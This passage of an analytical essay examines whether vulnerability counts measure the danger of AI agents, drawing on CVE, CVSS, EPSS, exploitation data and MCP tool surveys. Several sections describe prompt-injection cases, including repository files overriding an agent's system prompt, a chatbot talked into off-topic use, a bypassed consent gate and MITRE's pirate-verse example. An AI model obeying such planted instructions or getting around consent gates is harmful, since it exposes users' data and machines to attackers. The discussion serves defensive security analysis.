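More recently, the CVE total has been the higher one. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) compares 48,175 published CVEs for 2025 with 44,146 vulnerabilities in VulnDB, and concludes that at least 4,000 of the CVEs weren't distinct vulnerabilities. Some of the gap arises because the year in a CVE identifier can differ from the year of disclosure. Some comes from what Jericho calls farming, in which researchers collect several identifiers for the same flaw, often in hobby web software that its author has copied and lightly redesigned. VulnDB also marked 311 of the year's disclosures as not being vulnerabilities.

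A change in who assigns identifiers can also change the total. The Linux kernel team became a numbering authority in February 2024, on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug", and by 2025 it was the third-largest source of CVEs. In a product comparison that spans that date, Linux would appear to get much worse because of the policy change.

Vulnerability counts would mislead even if the list were perfectly accurate, because most entries describe flaws that someone has found and fixed. A high count may mean that the code was bad or that people searched it hard, and nobody knows how many flaws remain. *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates this problem with a choice between two aircraft. The first aircraft's mechanic has a 1,000-point checklist and has found no problems. The second's has a clipboard full of repairs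 from the past ten years and can explain each one. Preferring software because it has fewer CVEs is like choosing the first aircraft, though most people would choose the second.

The article also warns that engineers who are punished for each mistake they admit will learn to stop admitting them. This matters for AI agents because a developer that is its own numbering authority can keep its CVE count down by declining to issue identifiers.

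### How academics use CVEs

Schloegel and colleagues studied what happens when CVE counts are treated as a sign of merit. They searched 7,785 papers from the four leading academic security conferences between 1999 and 2024, and found that the share mentioning a CVE rose from 10.7 per cent in 2010–2014 to 18.7 per cent in 2020–2024. The 304 papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed to have found flaws with assigned CVEs listed 1,803 CVEs in total. The researchers traced what the software's maintainers had done about each one, and at least two of four security experts judged every case.

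The study's main finding is that 34 per cent of these CVEs had no public confirmation or were disputed. This figure overstates the problem, because almost half of those records were still in the reserved state, with no public information to judge. Maintainers had openly opposed only 52 of the CVEs. The table regroups the study's figures by who assigned the CVE.

| Who assigned the CVE | CVEs | Fixed or confirmed | Opposed | Unclear |
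|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers, for their own products | 505 | 499 | 3 | 3 |
| MITRE | 626 | 408 | 36 | 182 |
| Others covering third-party software | 398 | 282 | 13 | 103 |
| Not yet public | 274 | – | – | 274 |

Makers agreed with nearly all the CVEs they had assigned themselves and with about two-thirds of MITRE's. A maker normally checks a bug before assigning it a CVE, but may also refuse to assign a CVE to a real bug, so the makers' records aren't necessarily a better measure of danger. One person in the study's survey described a maker that wouldn't assign a CVE because it didn't want to fix the bug, or couldn't.

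One of the doubtful records, CVE-2020-28435, reports command injection in a JavaScript library for running the video program ffmpeg. The library's "execute" function is meant to pass its input to the command shell, so someone had recorded an available action as a flaw. By the same reasoning, every agent with a command tool would get a CVE.

Of the 103 authors and reviewers surveyed, 54 per cent wrongly believed that someone must verify a flaw before it gets a CVE. Two-thirds thought CVEs shouldn't influence whether a conference accepts a paper, but 68 per cent said that CVEs improved their own impression of one. A small experiment tested for hidden bias. Before learning the survey's purpose, half the participants read an invented abstract that mentioned "several CVEs", and the other half read one that mentioned "several vulnerabilities". The two groups' ratings of the work's real-world impact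 did not differ significantly (p = 0.13).

The sample consists of flaws that academics chose to write about, so it doesn't give an error rate for the whole CVE list. Of these flaws, 38 per cent came from fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd inputs to make it crash. An earlier study of fuzzing papers found fixes for only 43 per cent of their CVEs, compared with 63 per cent in this sample. Most of the ignored reports outside the newer study's scope came from three papers.

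### Where counts remain useful

These criticisms apply most strongly to comparisons between products. Within one product, the same people usually assign the CVEs under the same policy, so more of the bias cancels out. A team that changes how its agent handles file names can reasonably check whether reports of file-name flaws fall afterwards. The comparison still fails if people start searching for flaws more or less than before. Christey and Martin describe two researchers who sharply raised the count for a single product from 2012 onwards. A long history of flaws also helps a buyer estimate how much patching to expect, even if it doesn't show that the product is dangerous.

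Communications of the ACM proposes using the number of reported vulnerabilities as the denominator of a ratio. Its example is type recidivism:

type recidivism = vulnerabilities of a type already reported in the project ÷ all vulnerabilities reported in the project

If a project's six reports are, in order, a file-name flaw, three command injections, a memory error and another file-name flaw, then three of the six repeat an earlier type, and the ratio of repeats to reports is 0.5. A high ratio suggests that the team patches individual flaws without reviewing the design behind them. The ratio improves on a plain count because it is undefined for a project with no reports, whereas a count would give that project a perfect score. However, it tends to rise as a project ages, because the first report can never be a repeat and, after hundreds of reports, few types are still new. It therefore works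 best for comparing projects with similar numbers of reports.

### Which agent failures get a CVE

GCVE lists 19 CVEs under CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection. They range widely:

- In GitLab's AI code review, a logged-in user could obtain information from projects closed to that user. A GitLab employee found the flaw, which scored 4.3.
- In Salesforce's Agentforce Vibes coding extension, an attacker could manipulate configuration files. CISA scored this at 5.3.
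- In the Eclipse Theia development environment, as another GCVE listing records, certain files in a repository could override the AI agent's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.
- Users of a chatbot called Millie could talk it into answering questions outside its intended subject, and so use its maker's paid access to an OpenAI model for their own purposes.

The Millie flaw scored 8.7 under CVSS 4.0, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE. Under the same version, Amazon gave 7.5 to a flaw that could let a stranger run commands on the host machine. Two assessors had filled in the same form differently, and a ranking by severity would put the chatbot first. (The Millie record also lists version 3.6.0 both as the affected version and as the one with the fix.)

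In each case, an outsider or user crossed a boundary in a particular product. The wiped project folder and the invoice agent's contract would get no record, because neither involved an attacker.

Nineteen is tiny next to the 48,175 CVEs in 2025 alone, and it surely undercounts the recorded prompt-injection flaws. In *CWE-1427*, MITRE tells analysts that a different entry may fit if the flaw involves untrusted third-party text, as in indirect prompt injection, or jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to ignore its restrictions. A neighbouring entry, CWE-1426, covers products that fail to check a generative model's output. If injected text leads to an attacker's code running, an analyst may reasonably file the flaw under the much older entry for code injection.

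Filing mistakes matter more when the numbers are this small. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 17 CVEs under the same entry, none of them on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. One is a flaw that can make building-control software load an attacker's file instead of the right one. It has no apparent connection to language models, and someone probably meant to type CWE-427.

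### Whether prompt injection can be patched

MITRE classifies prompt injection under command injection and rates careful handling of user input as a highly effective remedy. It gives the example of a chatbot that explains the difference between two CWE entries. An attacker types the second entry's number followed by an instruction to write pirate verse, and the chatbot follows it. The fix is to reject any input that isn't "CWE-" followed by digits, which works because the chatbot needs only two numbers from the user. It wouldn't work for an assistant that reads email, because the assistant needs the whole message and no pattern distinguishes a colleague's request from an attacker's.

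For that case, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre offers better guidance. In a post for the centre, David C warns against filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The post recommends using ordinary code to restrict what the system can do, and adds that if the remaining risk is intolerable, the job may be a poor use for a language model. It also points out that websites suffered a decade of SQL injection breaches before better defaults made them rare, and that agents could suffer a similar run of breaches without a comparable fix.

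Amazon's fix fits this advice. Version 0.8.0 closes the route around the consent gate, which is ordinary code. The CVE is closed, but the model is still susceptible to the kind of planted instruction that made the attack possible. It can still request a harmful command, which the user then has to refuse at the gate.

If every agent that reads untrusted text has this flaw, counting it adds one to each agent's total and doesn't change their order. The count then ranks agents only by their other flaws. That ranking could reflect danger only if the shared flaw did about the same harm in each agent, but MITRE describes its consequences as "entirely contextual", ranging from offensive language to an attacker's code running on the machine.

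Ranking agents by flaw count can be badly wrong, as the two invented agents show. Planted instructions cost the search agent's owner 500 dollars a year and the office agent's owner 20,000. Suppose each ordinary flaw adds 200 dollars a year for either owner. The search agent would need at least 98 more ordinary flaws than the office agent to be the more dangerous of the two, but a count would rank it as more dangerous if it had just one more. A count is more useful for comparing two agents with the same tools and the same model, because their losses from planted instructions are roughly equal.

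The total also depends on how the numbering authorities record a shared flaw. Schloegel and colleagues note that flaws in processor design such as Spectre often get a single CVE, although fixing them takes patches to firmware, operating systems and applications. A single CVE for prompt injection in language models would not change any agent's own count, whereas a CVE for each successful attack would give the highest counts to the agents that researchers attack most.

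Counting only errors in the code that enforces an agent's limits avoids some of this problem, since makers can fix those errors and agents differ in how many they have. But an agent can only have such errors if it has limits. Amazon's tool has a CVE because its consent gate could be bypassed. A similar agent whose owner knowingly lets it run commands without asking anyone has no gate to bypass, so its count is one lower.

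## How often a published flaw is used in an attack

Records of real attacks show that attackers use only a small share of published flaws, and that the likelihood of use differs enormously from one flaw to the next. This variation makes a flaw count a poor measure of danger. An agent with twelve published flaws is not necessarily about twelve times as likely to be attacked through one of them as an agent with a single flaw.

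### CVSS as a test for exploitation

US government guidance used to tell organisations to consult CVSS base scores when deciding which flaws to fix first. In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) examined that advice by treating the score as a medical test, with a score of 6 or more as a positive result and use in a real attack as the illness. Their record of real attacks came from the security company Symantec, whose products had detected attempts to exploit 1,277 different CVEs. They compared this record with three other collections.

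| Collection | Flaws | Share that Symantec had seen in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit kits (attack software sold to criminals) | 114 | 75.7% |
| Exploit-DB (published demonstration code), without the flaws in the kits | 8,122 before removing overlaps | 4.1% |
| National Vulnerability Database (NVD), without the flaws in either of the others | 49,599 before removing overlaps | 2.1% |

For the NVD, 78.7 per cent of attacked flaws scored 6 or more (the test's sensitivity), and 44.4 per cent of unattacked flaws scored below 6 (its specificity). The study's totals imply roughly the following split.

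| CVSS score | Attacked | Not attacked | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 1,005 | 26,879 | 3.6% |
| Below 6 | 272 | 21,443 | 1.3% |

Flaws with a higher score were nearly three times as likely to be in Symantec's record, so the score carries some information. But anyone following the rule would have fixed about 27 unattacked flaws for each attacked one, and would have left 272 attacked flaws unfixed.

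Some flaws may appear unattacked only because they are in old or obscure software that Symantec didn't watch. To allow for this, Allodi and Massacci borrowed a design from studies of smoking and lung cancer. They drew 400 random samples from each collection, matched to the attacked flaws by the kind of damage each flaw allows. In the matched NVD samples, attackers had used 5 per cent of the flaws that scored 6 or more and 1.4 per cent of the rest, a difference of about 3.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 5.3). The difference was 10.5 points among flaws with published demonstration code and 61.7 points among those in exploit kits.

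The study compares these gaps with the 43 per cent reduction in deaths from wearing a seat belt, and concludes that patching by score alone achieves very little. This comparison somewhat understates the value of CVSS, because the seat-belt figure is a proportional reduction, while 3.5 points is the difference between two small percentages. Proportionally, the rate of attack was about 70 per cent lower for low-scoring flaws. The main weakness of CVSS is its specificity, which fell to 24 per cent in the matched samples, meaning that about three in four flaws that nobody attacked still scored 6 or more.

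Part of the reason is that half of the score, the part that rates how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw, barely varies. Almost every flaw in all four collections got between 8 and 10 on it. Attackers seemed to weigh effort against reward instead. Flaws of medium difficulty and high impact made up 32.5 per cent of those in Symantec's record but under 8 per cent of those in the NVD. However, Symantec's record mostly reflects attacks on the general public, and an attacker targeting one company may choose differently.

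### How EPSS estimates the chance of exploitation

CVSS was designed to rate severity, so criticizing it for predicting attacks poorly may be unfair. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), published by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, is meant to predict attacks. It works in four steps.

1. Its makers collect information about every CVE. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), this includes the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS ratings, mentions online and any public exploit code.
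2. They train a machine-learning model on records of which flaws attackers have exploited. The first version had only 16 variables, so that it would fit in a spreadsheet, and the third had about 1,500.
3. Each day, the model gives every CVE a probability between 0 and 1 that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days.
4. The makers check the scores against what happened. One test in Empirical Security's *EPSS* takes the scores from 1 February 2025 and compares them with the exploitation recorded over the following 30 days.

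Empirical Security, the company that builds the model, judges it by two standard measures under new names:

coverage (recall) = exploited flaws selected ÷ all exploited flaws

efficiency (precision) = exploited flaws selected ÷ all flaws selected

A third measure, effort, is the share of all flaws that someone following the rule would have to fix. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the fourth version of EPSS with the common rule of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more under CVSS. It sets the EPSS threshold so that both rules cover about the same share of the exploited flaws.

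| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Fix flaws above an EPSS threshold | 6% | about the same | 47% |

That is about an eighth of the work for the same protection. The fifth version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for the new model and 0.514 for the old one on the same data. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random guess about 0.025.

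These results come from FIRST, which makes EPSS, and *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* notes that FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or the model. Anyone can download the daily scores, though, and test them against a different record of attacks. EPSS leaves out how much damage an attack would do. Like the CVSS base score, it also leaves out what protections the owner has.

### A test without hindsight

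Many flaws with a high EPSS score are already in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, so a list of top scores can look more predictive than it is. Cisco Talos (2026), the company's security research arm, found 32 CVEs with a CVSS score of 9 or more and an EPSS score of at least 50 per cent, 25 of which were already in the catalogue.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, removed this advantage. They took the CVEs published in two periods and reconstructed each one's scores as of 30 days after publication. They excluded every flaw CISA had already listed, then picked the top 5 per cent by CVSS and the top 5 per cent by EPSS. Then they checked which flaws CISA added to its catalogue over the next 180 days.

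| CVEs published | Eligible flaws | Flaws on each list | Later added by CISA | Of these, on the CVSS list | On the EPSS list | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 758 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

EPSS was clearly better in 2025. A random 5 per cent of the flaws would have included about two of the 40. For early 2026 the numbers are too small to separate the scores, and the CVSS result depends partly on how ties are broken. Many flaws share a CVSS score of 9.8, so the score alone filled only 169 of the 758 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled the other 589 with the earliest published of the tied flaws, but a different choice among them could have caught anywhere from one to five. In 2025, even the best choice among tied flaws would have caught only nine. Both periods ended before version 5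 of EPSS came out, so the test can't show whether it would have done better.

The CVSS results also depended on who supplied the scores. Without the scores from numbering authorities and other outside providers, which NIST now mostly relies on, CVSS would have caught one flaw in 2025 and none in early 2026.

The two tests of EPSS covered different sets of flaws, so their efficiency figures of 47 per cent and 0.8 per cent (16 of 1,919) do not contradict each other. Empirical Security counts every flaw with exploitation activity in the month, about 12,000 of them. Many are presumably old flaws that attackers had also used the month before, which makes them easy to predict. Martinuz and Ceravolo looked only at recent flaws with no known exploitation. Predicting those is harder, and it is the problem that a buyer of a new agent would usually have.

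The figure is low mostly because the base rate is low. Only 40 of the 38,368 flaws from 2025 entered the catalogue in the test window, or about one in 960. Even a far better test, with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, would correctly flag 36 of the 40 but also flag a tenth of the other 38,328, or 3,833 flaws. Fewer than 1 per cent of the 3,869 flaws on its list would enter the catalogue. Any test for something this rare will produce mostly false alarms unless its specificity is extremely high.

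At the same rate, an agent with twelve average, independent flaws has about a 1.2 per cent chance that at least one enters the catalogue in the test window. An agent with one average flaw has about a 0.1 per cent chance. The ratio is about twelve to one, but flaws are rarely average. EPSS gave one flaw from December 2025, CVE-2025-68613, a 3.5 per cent chance of exploitation a week after publication and a 63.8 per cent chance three weeks later. CISA listed it the following March. One flaw like that outweighs hundreds of average ones, so an assessor learns more from looking up each flaw than from counting them.

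### What counts as an exploited flaw

All of these results depend on somebody's list of exploited flaws, and the lists differ in size by a factor of hundreds.

| Who counts | What goes into the total | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical Security | Every CVE with exploitation activity during the month, however old | About 12,000 a month |
| VulnCheck | CVEs of any age with a first report of exploitation in the period | 884 in 2025; 495 in the first half of 2026 |
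| Google | CVEs that were both new and exploited in the period | 127 in 2025; 141 from January to August 2026 |

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, and Google both describe their totals as exploited vulnerabilities, but VulnCheck's total for 2025 is 884 and Google's is 127. The totals differ partly because the two treat old flaws differently. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes Google's figure as covering flaws disclosed and exploited in the same period. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 47.7 per cent of its flaws, or about 422, had a 2025 identifier, which is still more than three times Google's total.

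The rest probably comes from where the reports originate. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), 79 sources were each the first to report exploitation of at least one of VulnCheck's 495 flaws. The largest was Patchstack, which specialises in the website software WordPress. A third of the 495 were in WordPress plugins and other software for managing websites. A group that mostly investigates break-ins at large organisations would see fewer of these.

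CISA's catalogue is even narrower. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws against its "canaries", real vulnerable machines it puts online to attract attacks. CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. The count of 40 flaws in Martinuz and Ceravolo's test is therefore a minimum, and some of the supposed false alarms may have been flaws that attackers did use. Nobody has a complete list of exploited flaws. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* proposes estimating their number statistically, partly to measure how many of them CISA's catalogue contains.

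### 2026 as a natural experiment

Events in 2026 came close to a natural experiment in which the number of known flaws changes suddenly while the software stays much the same. AI models had become good at finding flaws, and companies used them to search widely deployed software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines the consequences. According to its main figures, as given by Markovic (2026) in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited about one in 431 of the year's new flaws.

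The number of severe flaws published each month also rose. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major software makers and open-source projects. These makers and projects published about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find flaws by itself. Across all sources, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 2,035 severe CVEs in January, 7,045 in August and 7,995 in November. Epoch AI warns that greater interest in looking for flaws may explain some of the rise.

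If danger grew in proportion to the number of disclosed flaws, exploitation should have risen about as fast as disclosures. The table compares growth in disclosures with growth in newly exploited flaws. The Google row combines Google's exploitation figures with Epoch AI's CVE totals.

| Source of the exploitation figures | Periods compared | Rise in disclosures | Rise in newly exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
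| Google | Monthly average for January to August 2026, against 2025 | 79% | 67% |
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026, against the previous six months | 45% | 10% |
| CISA's catalogue | First nine months of 2026, against a year earlier | 105% | 37% |
| Rapid7 | Second quarter of 2026, against a year earlier | 100% (severe flaws only) | Roughly none |

The CISA row comes from *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026). Rosendahl points out that the catalogue had already grown by 30 per cent the year before, when disclosures were rising much more slowly. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 new severe CVEs in the quarter it studied, up from 4,268, while the number of newly exploited flaws stayed at around 40.

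Three of the four rows fit the view that finding a flaw and using it are largely separate activities. Google's figures fit it less well. One in 431 is a low rate, but exploitation in Google's data rose almost as fast as disclosures, and the growth was concentrated in serious flaws. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that high-risk flaws are only 3 per cent of disclosures, yet the 75 make up more than half of the 141 exploited flaws. Google's rating accounts for how reliably and widely an attacker could use a flaw, which may be why it separates dangerous flaws from harmless ones much better than CVSS does. Google's analysts may also have raised some ratings after seeing attacks.

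Attackers got better AI tools during the same months, which confounds the experiment. Zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before the software's maker knows about it, rose only from about 8 a month to 11. Most of the growth was in attacks on flaws that the maker had already announced and patched. Google's researchers think attackers may now be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch, work out what changed, and attack users who haven't installed the patch. If so, disclosing a flaw can temporarily raise the danger, even though the flaw already existed.

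### Flaws that AI found

Google's data give some reason to think that attackers might prefer the flaws that AI finds. Half of the flaws that AI had probably found would let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Google attributes this largely to people often pointing the tools at infrastructure and sensitive boundaries. After one AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, Google saw one group of attackers use it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week.

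Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, checked this more systematically and found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3 per cent) of 1,061 flaws that their finders credited to AI. In the same half-year, VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws was 1.4 per cent of the number of newly published CVEs. Garrity saw no sign in the data that AI-found flaws are more likely to be exploited.

That may be too reassuring, because the two percentages measure different things. The 1.4 per cent is the number of flaws first exploited in 2026, including old ones, divided by the number of new CVEs. The 1.3 per cent is the share of one particular set of flaws that attackers exploited. A closer comparison would use only the half-year's new CVEs. Epoch AI counted about 35,000 of these, and attackers exploited about 200 of them, or 0.6 per cent, within 31 days of publication. Some of the AI-found flaws had been public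 for longer than 31 days, so if most of them date from 2026, the right figure for comparison is between 0.6 and 1.4 per cent. On that basis, AI-found flaws could be exploited about as often as others or up to twice as often, and 14 cases are too few to tell which.

Garrity also traced the results of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings. Garrity could connect 126 of them to a published CVE, and one of those to a real attack. Garrity sees this as evidence that the danger was overhyped, and notes that more than 150 findings were still unpublished after Anthropic's own disclosure deadline.

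Any exploitation rate has to be calculated from the 126 findings with CVEs, not all 23,019, because a finding without a CVE can't appear in a catalogue of exploited CVEs even if attackers use it. One in 126 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 4 per cent. The project also aimed to get flaws fixed, so few attacks would be expected if it worked.

Flaws in AI products, as distinct from flaws found by AI, bear more directly on agents. Google tracked more than 1,500 new flaws in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, half of them in frameworks for building and coordinating agents, such as Flowise and Langflow. That is about 2.5 per cent of all the flaws disclosed. Garrity lists 28 AI-product flaws among VulnCheck's 495 exploited ones, or 5.7 per cent. The two companies use different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that attackers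 use flaws in AI products at least as readily as flaws elsewhere. Garrity thinks attackers are drawn to these products because they often hold privileged information and are easy to take over.

### Why the observed rate may be too low

An exploitation rate for recent flaws is always provisional. Among the flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days. Many of the flaws in Google's one-in-431 figure had been public for much less time than that. By Epoch AI's count, 39 per cent of the CVEs from January to August came out in July and August, so they had at most two months to be used in an attack. That share would have been 25 per cent if disclosures had been steady from month to month. A surge in disclosures therefore lowers the measured rate at first, even if attackers eventually use the same fraction as before. Rosendahl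 found that a third of the exploited flaws dated from 2025 or earlier.

Successful patching would also lower the rate. If a maker finds a flaw with AI, fixes it and sends the update to most users before publishing the CVE, attackers have few vulnerable systems left to target, even though the flaw may have been as dangerous as any other. According to Google, cloud companies often fix such flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE, so the count omits them.

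Attackers may also be short of time. Garrity's figure of roughly 200 flaws exploited within a month of publication is close to the 196 and 194 that VulnCheck recorded for 2024 and 2025, although far more flaws were available in 2026. Attackers who can use only a limited number of flaws will pick the most rewarding and ignore the rest, however many there are.

If the rate is low mainly because of delay, it should climb through 2027 for flaws published in 2026. If patching is responsible, it should stay low. If attackers' time is the limit, the number of exploited flaws could jump once AI does more of the work, even if the number of flaws stays the same. VulnCheck's median time to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which might be an early sign of this.

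### From exploitation to loss

A catalogue entry records that someone used a flaw, but not what the victim lost. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system, on 8 November 2026 (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). The company set up vulnerable copies in seven countries, and the first attacks arrived the next day. Over 23 days it recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, from only 12 internet addresses. The attackers stole database passwords and installed software to keep their access. VulnCheck's catalogue now lists all eight flaws as exploited, although the machines were decoys and no patient lost anything.

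An estimated 100,000 medical providers use the real OpenEMR, so the same attacks could do a great deal of harm elsewhere. How much depends on how many providers have left their systems unpatched and open to the internet, which can't be determined from the number of flaws or the number of attacks on decoys. The attacks on Langflow that VulnCheck observed led to stolen passwords, cryptocurrency mining on victims' machines, and attempts to reach other machines. The mining probably costs victims little. A stolen password might do no harm or might give an attacker access to the whole company's systems, depending on what it unlocks.

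To test whether flaws predict losses, someone would have to record each organisation's unpatched flaws and exposed services, wait a year, and see which organisations suffered a breach or made an insurance claim. The size of the organisations would confound the results. Suppose 100 large firms have 200 unpatched flaws each and 100 small firms have ten each, and over the year 20 of the large firms and two of the small ones suffer a breach. The firms with more flaws had ten times as many breaches, but large firms also have more staff to deceive, more suppliers and more worth stealing, and any of these could account for the whole difference. The comparison therefore has to be between firms of similar size and business.

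Slow patching may go along with weak passwords, missing backups and a small security team. An insurer that only wants to set a price can therefore use unpatched flaws as a sign of general neglect, but an owner who wants to know what patching will achieve needs to know whether the flaws themselves cause the losses. For an AI agent, the equivalent mistake would be to attribute a good safety record to a low flaw count when the record came from a careful owner who gave the agent very little access.

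Some of the most expensive attacks also begin with flaws that are not yet public, so no count could have included them. VulnCheck reports that 56.4 per cent of the 2025 CVEs linked to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, first became known because attackers were already using them.

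## Surveys of agent tools: actions listed and flaws counted in MCP servers

MCP servers, the programs that supply agents with tools, are better than exploitation records for comparing lists of actions with counts of flaws, because those records cover software of every kind and agents are a small part of it. Thousands of MCP servers are open source. Since the protocol appeared in late 2024, some researchers have listed the actions the servers offer and others have searched their code for flaws.

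### Beek's survey of actions

Beek, a threat-intelligence specialist, thought most warnings about AI agents relied on hypothetical cases or deliberately unsafe demonstrations. To find out what real servers expose, Beek ran a five-step survey, published in February 2026.

1. Search GitHub for code that imports the MCP software libraries.
2. Try to start each server, and drop those that fail.
3. Extract the tools and their input schemas from the servers that run.
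4. Sort the tools by what they can do, "independent of whether they contained known vulnerabilities".
5. Rank the servers by the density and type of the actions they offer.

| Class of action | What it covers | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Filesystem access | Reading and writing files | Medium |
| HTTP requests | Fetching material from web addresses | Medium |
| Database queries | Retrieving structured data | Low |
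| Process execution | Running commands or scripts on the machine | Rare |
| Orchestration | Chaining tools, planning or controlling agents | Occasional |
| Read-only search | Restricted lookups | Not given |

Beek also rated the inputs that tools accept. A tool that takes any web address or file path is high-risk, and one that accepts only values from a fixed list is low-risk. The six classes don't reflect this difference. A tool that opens any file on the machine and a tool that opens one of three named reports both count as filesystem access, but an attacker can do much more with the first.

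Like the theorists of dangerous combinations, Beek considers most single actions fairly harmless and worries about servers that offer several. For example, a server that can both fetch web pages and write files could let an attacker plant content that stays on the machine. One that combines database queries with orchestration could automate data theft. A shorter version of the survey on Rapid7's website adds a combination of three actions, in which an agent fetches a page, plans, and runs code. Neither version gives the number of servers that had any of these combinations.

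That is the survey's main weakness. It doesn't give the number of servers either, and it describes frequencies only in words, so "rare" could mean 1 per cent or 10 per cent. The Rapid7 version refers readers to the longer article for the data sets, but the article contains none, and it leaves out the ranking of servers from step 5.

Dropping servers that fail to start is reasonable, but it can skew the sample. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) managed to start 86.3 per cent of the Python servers they tried but only 11.9 per cent of the Rust ones.

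Beek also reaches a wrong conclusion by calling command execution a vulnerability when the method counted actions. If few servers have a tool that runs commands, then few developers chose to provide one. Beek takes this rarity as a sign that input checks and sandboxes work better than people think, but it isn't evidence of how well they work. The Rapid7 version avoids this mistake by calling code execution the least common "capability".

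### Pynt's estimate for several servers together

The security company Pynt (2025) had already reported that 72 per cent of 281 servers exposed at least one sensitive capability, a category that ranged from basic file operations to calls to cloud services. According to the news summary *MCP Poses Security Risks*, Pynt classed 9 per cent of the servers as high-risk because they had two traits that together could let an attacker's instructions take effect without the user's approval.

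Pynt describes this 9 per cent as the "exploitation risk" of a single server, and estimates that the risk rises to 92 per cent for a system with ten. It hasn't disclosed the formula. The obvious candidate gives a lower answer. If an owner picks ten servers at random, the chance that at least one is high-risk is

1 − (1 − 0.09)¹⁰ = 0.61

or 61 per cent. The gap might come from combinations across servers, where one server reads an attacker's text and another acts on it. The researcher did demonstrate attacks of this kind on real setups. But nobody can check the estimate without the formula, and calling it a risk of exploitation is misleading in any case. The 9 per cent is the share of servers that an attacker could probably exploit, and the chance of exploitation also depends on how often attackers try.

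*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examined 341 MCP clients, the programs that connect to servers, and found that 80.9 per cent supported only one server at a time, so most of them could not have combined ten.

### Stein's study of published and downloaded tools

Stein studied far more tools than Beek or Pynt, but read the servers' documentation rather than running the servers. Stein gathered 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and a registry called Smithery, then removed unpopular entries, duplicates and projects that weren't servers. The remaining 19,388 servers listed 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

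A language model sorted the tools by direct impact, using NIST's division into perception, reasoning and action, and by generality. A narrow tool works in a restricted setting, such as one company's payment service, while a general tool, such as one that controls a web browser, can do almost anything in an open setting.

Experts checked samples of the model's work. On direct impact, 14 experts agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.7 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On generality, six experts agreed with it 72 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.3, so the generality figures are less reliable.

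| Class of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (overlaps with the rows above) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

General-purpose tools make up about one in seven of the tools developers publish but almost half of those that people download. Beek's survey counted servers without weighting them by use, so many agents could have command execution even though the survey found it to be rare among servers.

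Action tools rose from 27 per cent to 65 per cent of monthly downloads over the 16 months, and from 21 per cent to 71 per cent among tools from registered companies. Most of the growth came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Stein's usage figures are based on download data for 3,854 of the servers, and they count each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If someone installed a server with nine action tools and one perception tool, and the agent only ever used the perception tool, this would still count as nine uses of action tools and one of a perception tool. The 65 per cent therefore measures what people equipped their agents to do, and the agents may have acted much less often.

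*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) overstates Stein's result by citing it as a shift to "high-stakes action tools". Stein found that most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files, with finance as the main exception. The stakes ratings also apply to occupations, and a tool may help with only a minor part of the job. For instance, the medical tools in the sample could process images but couldn't authorise prescriptions.

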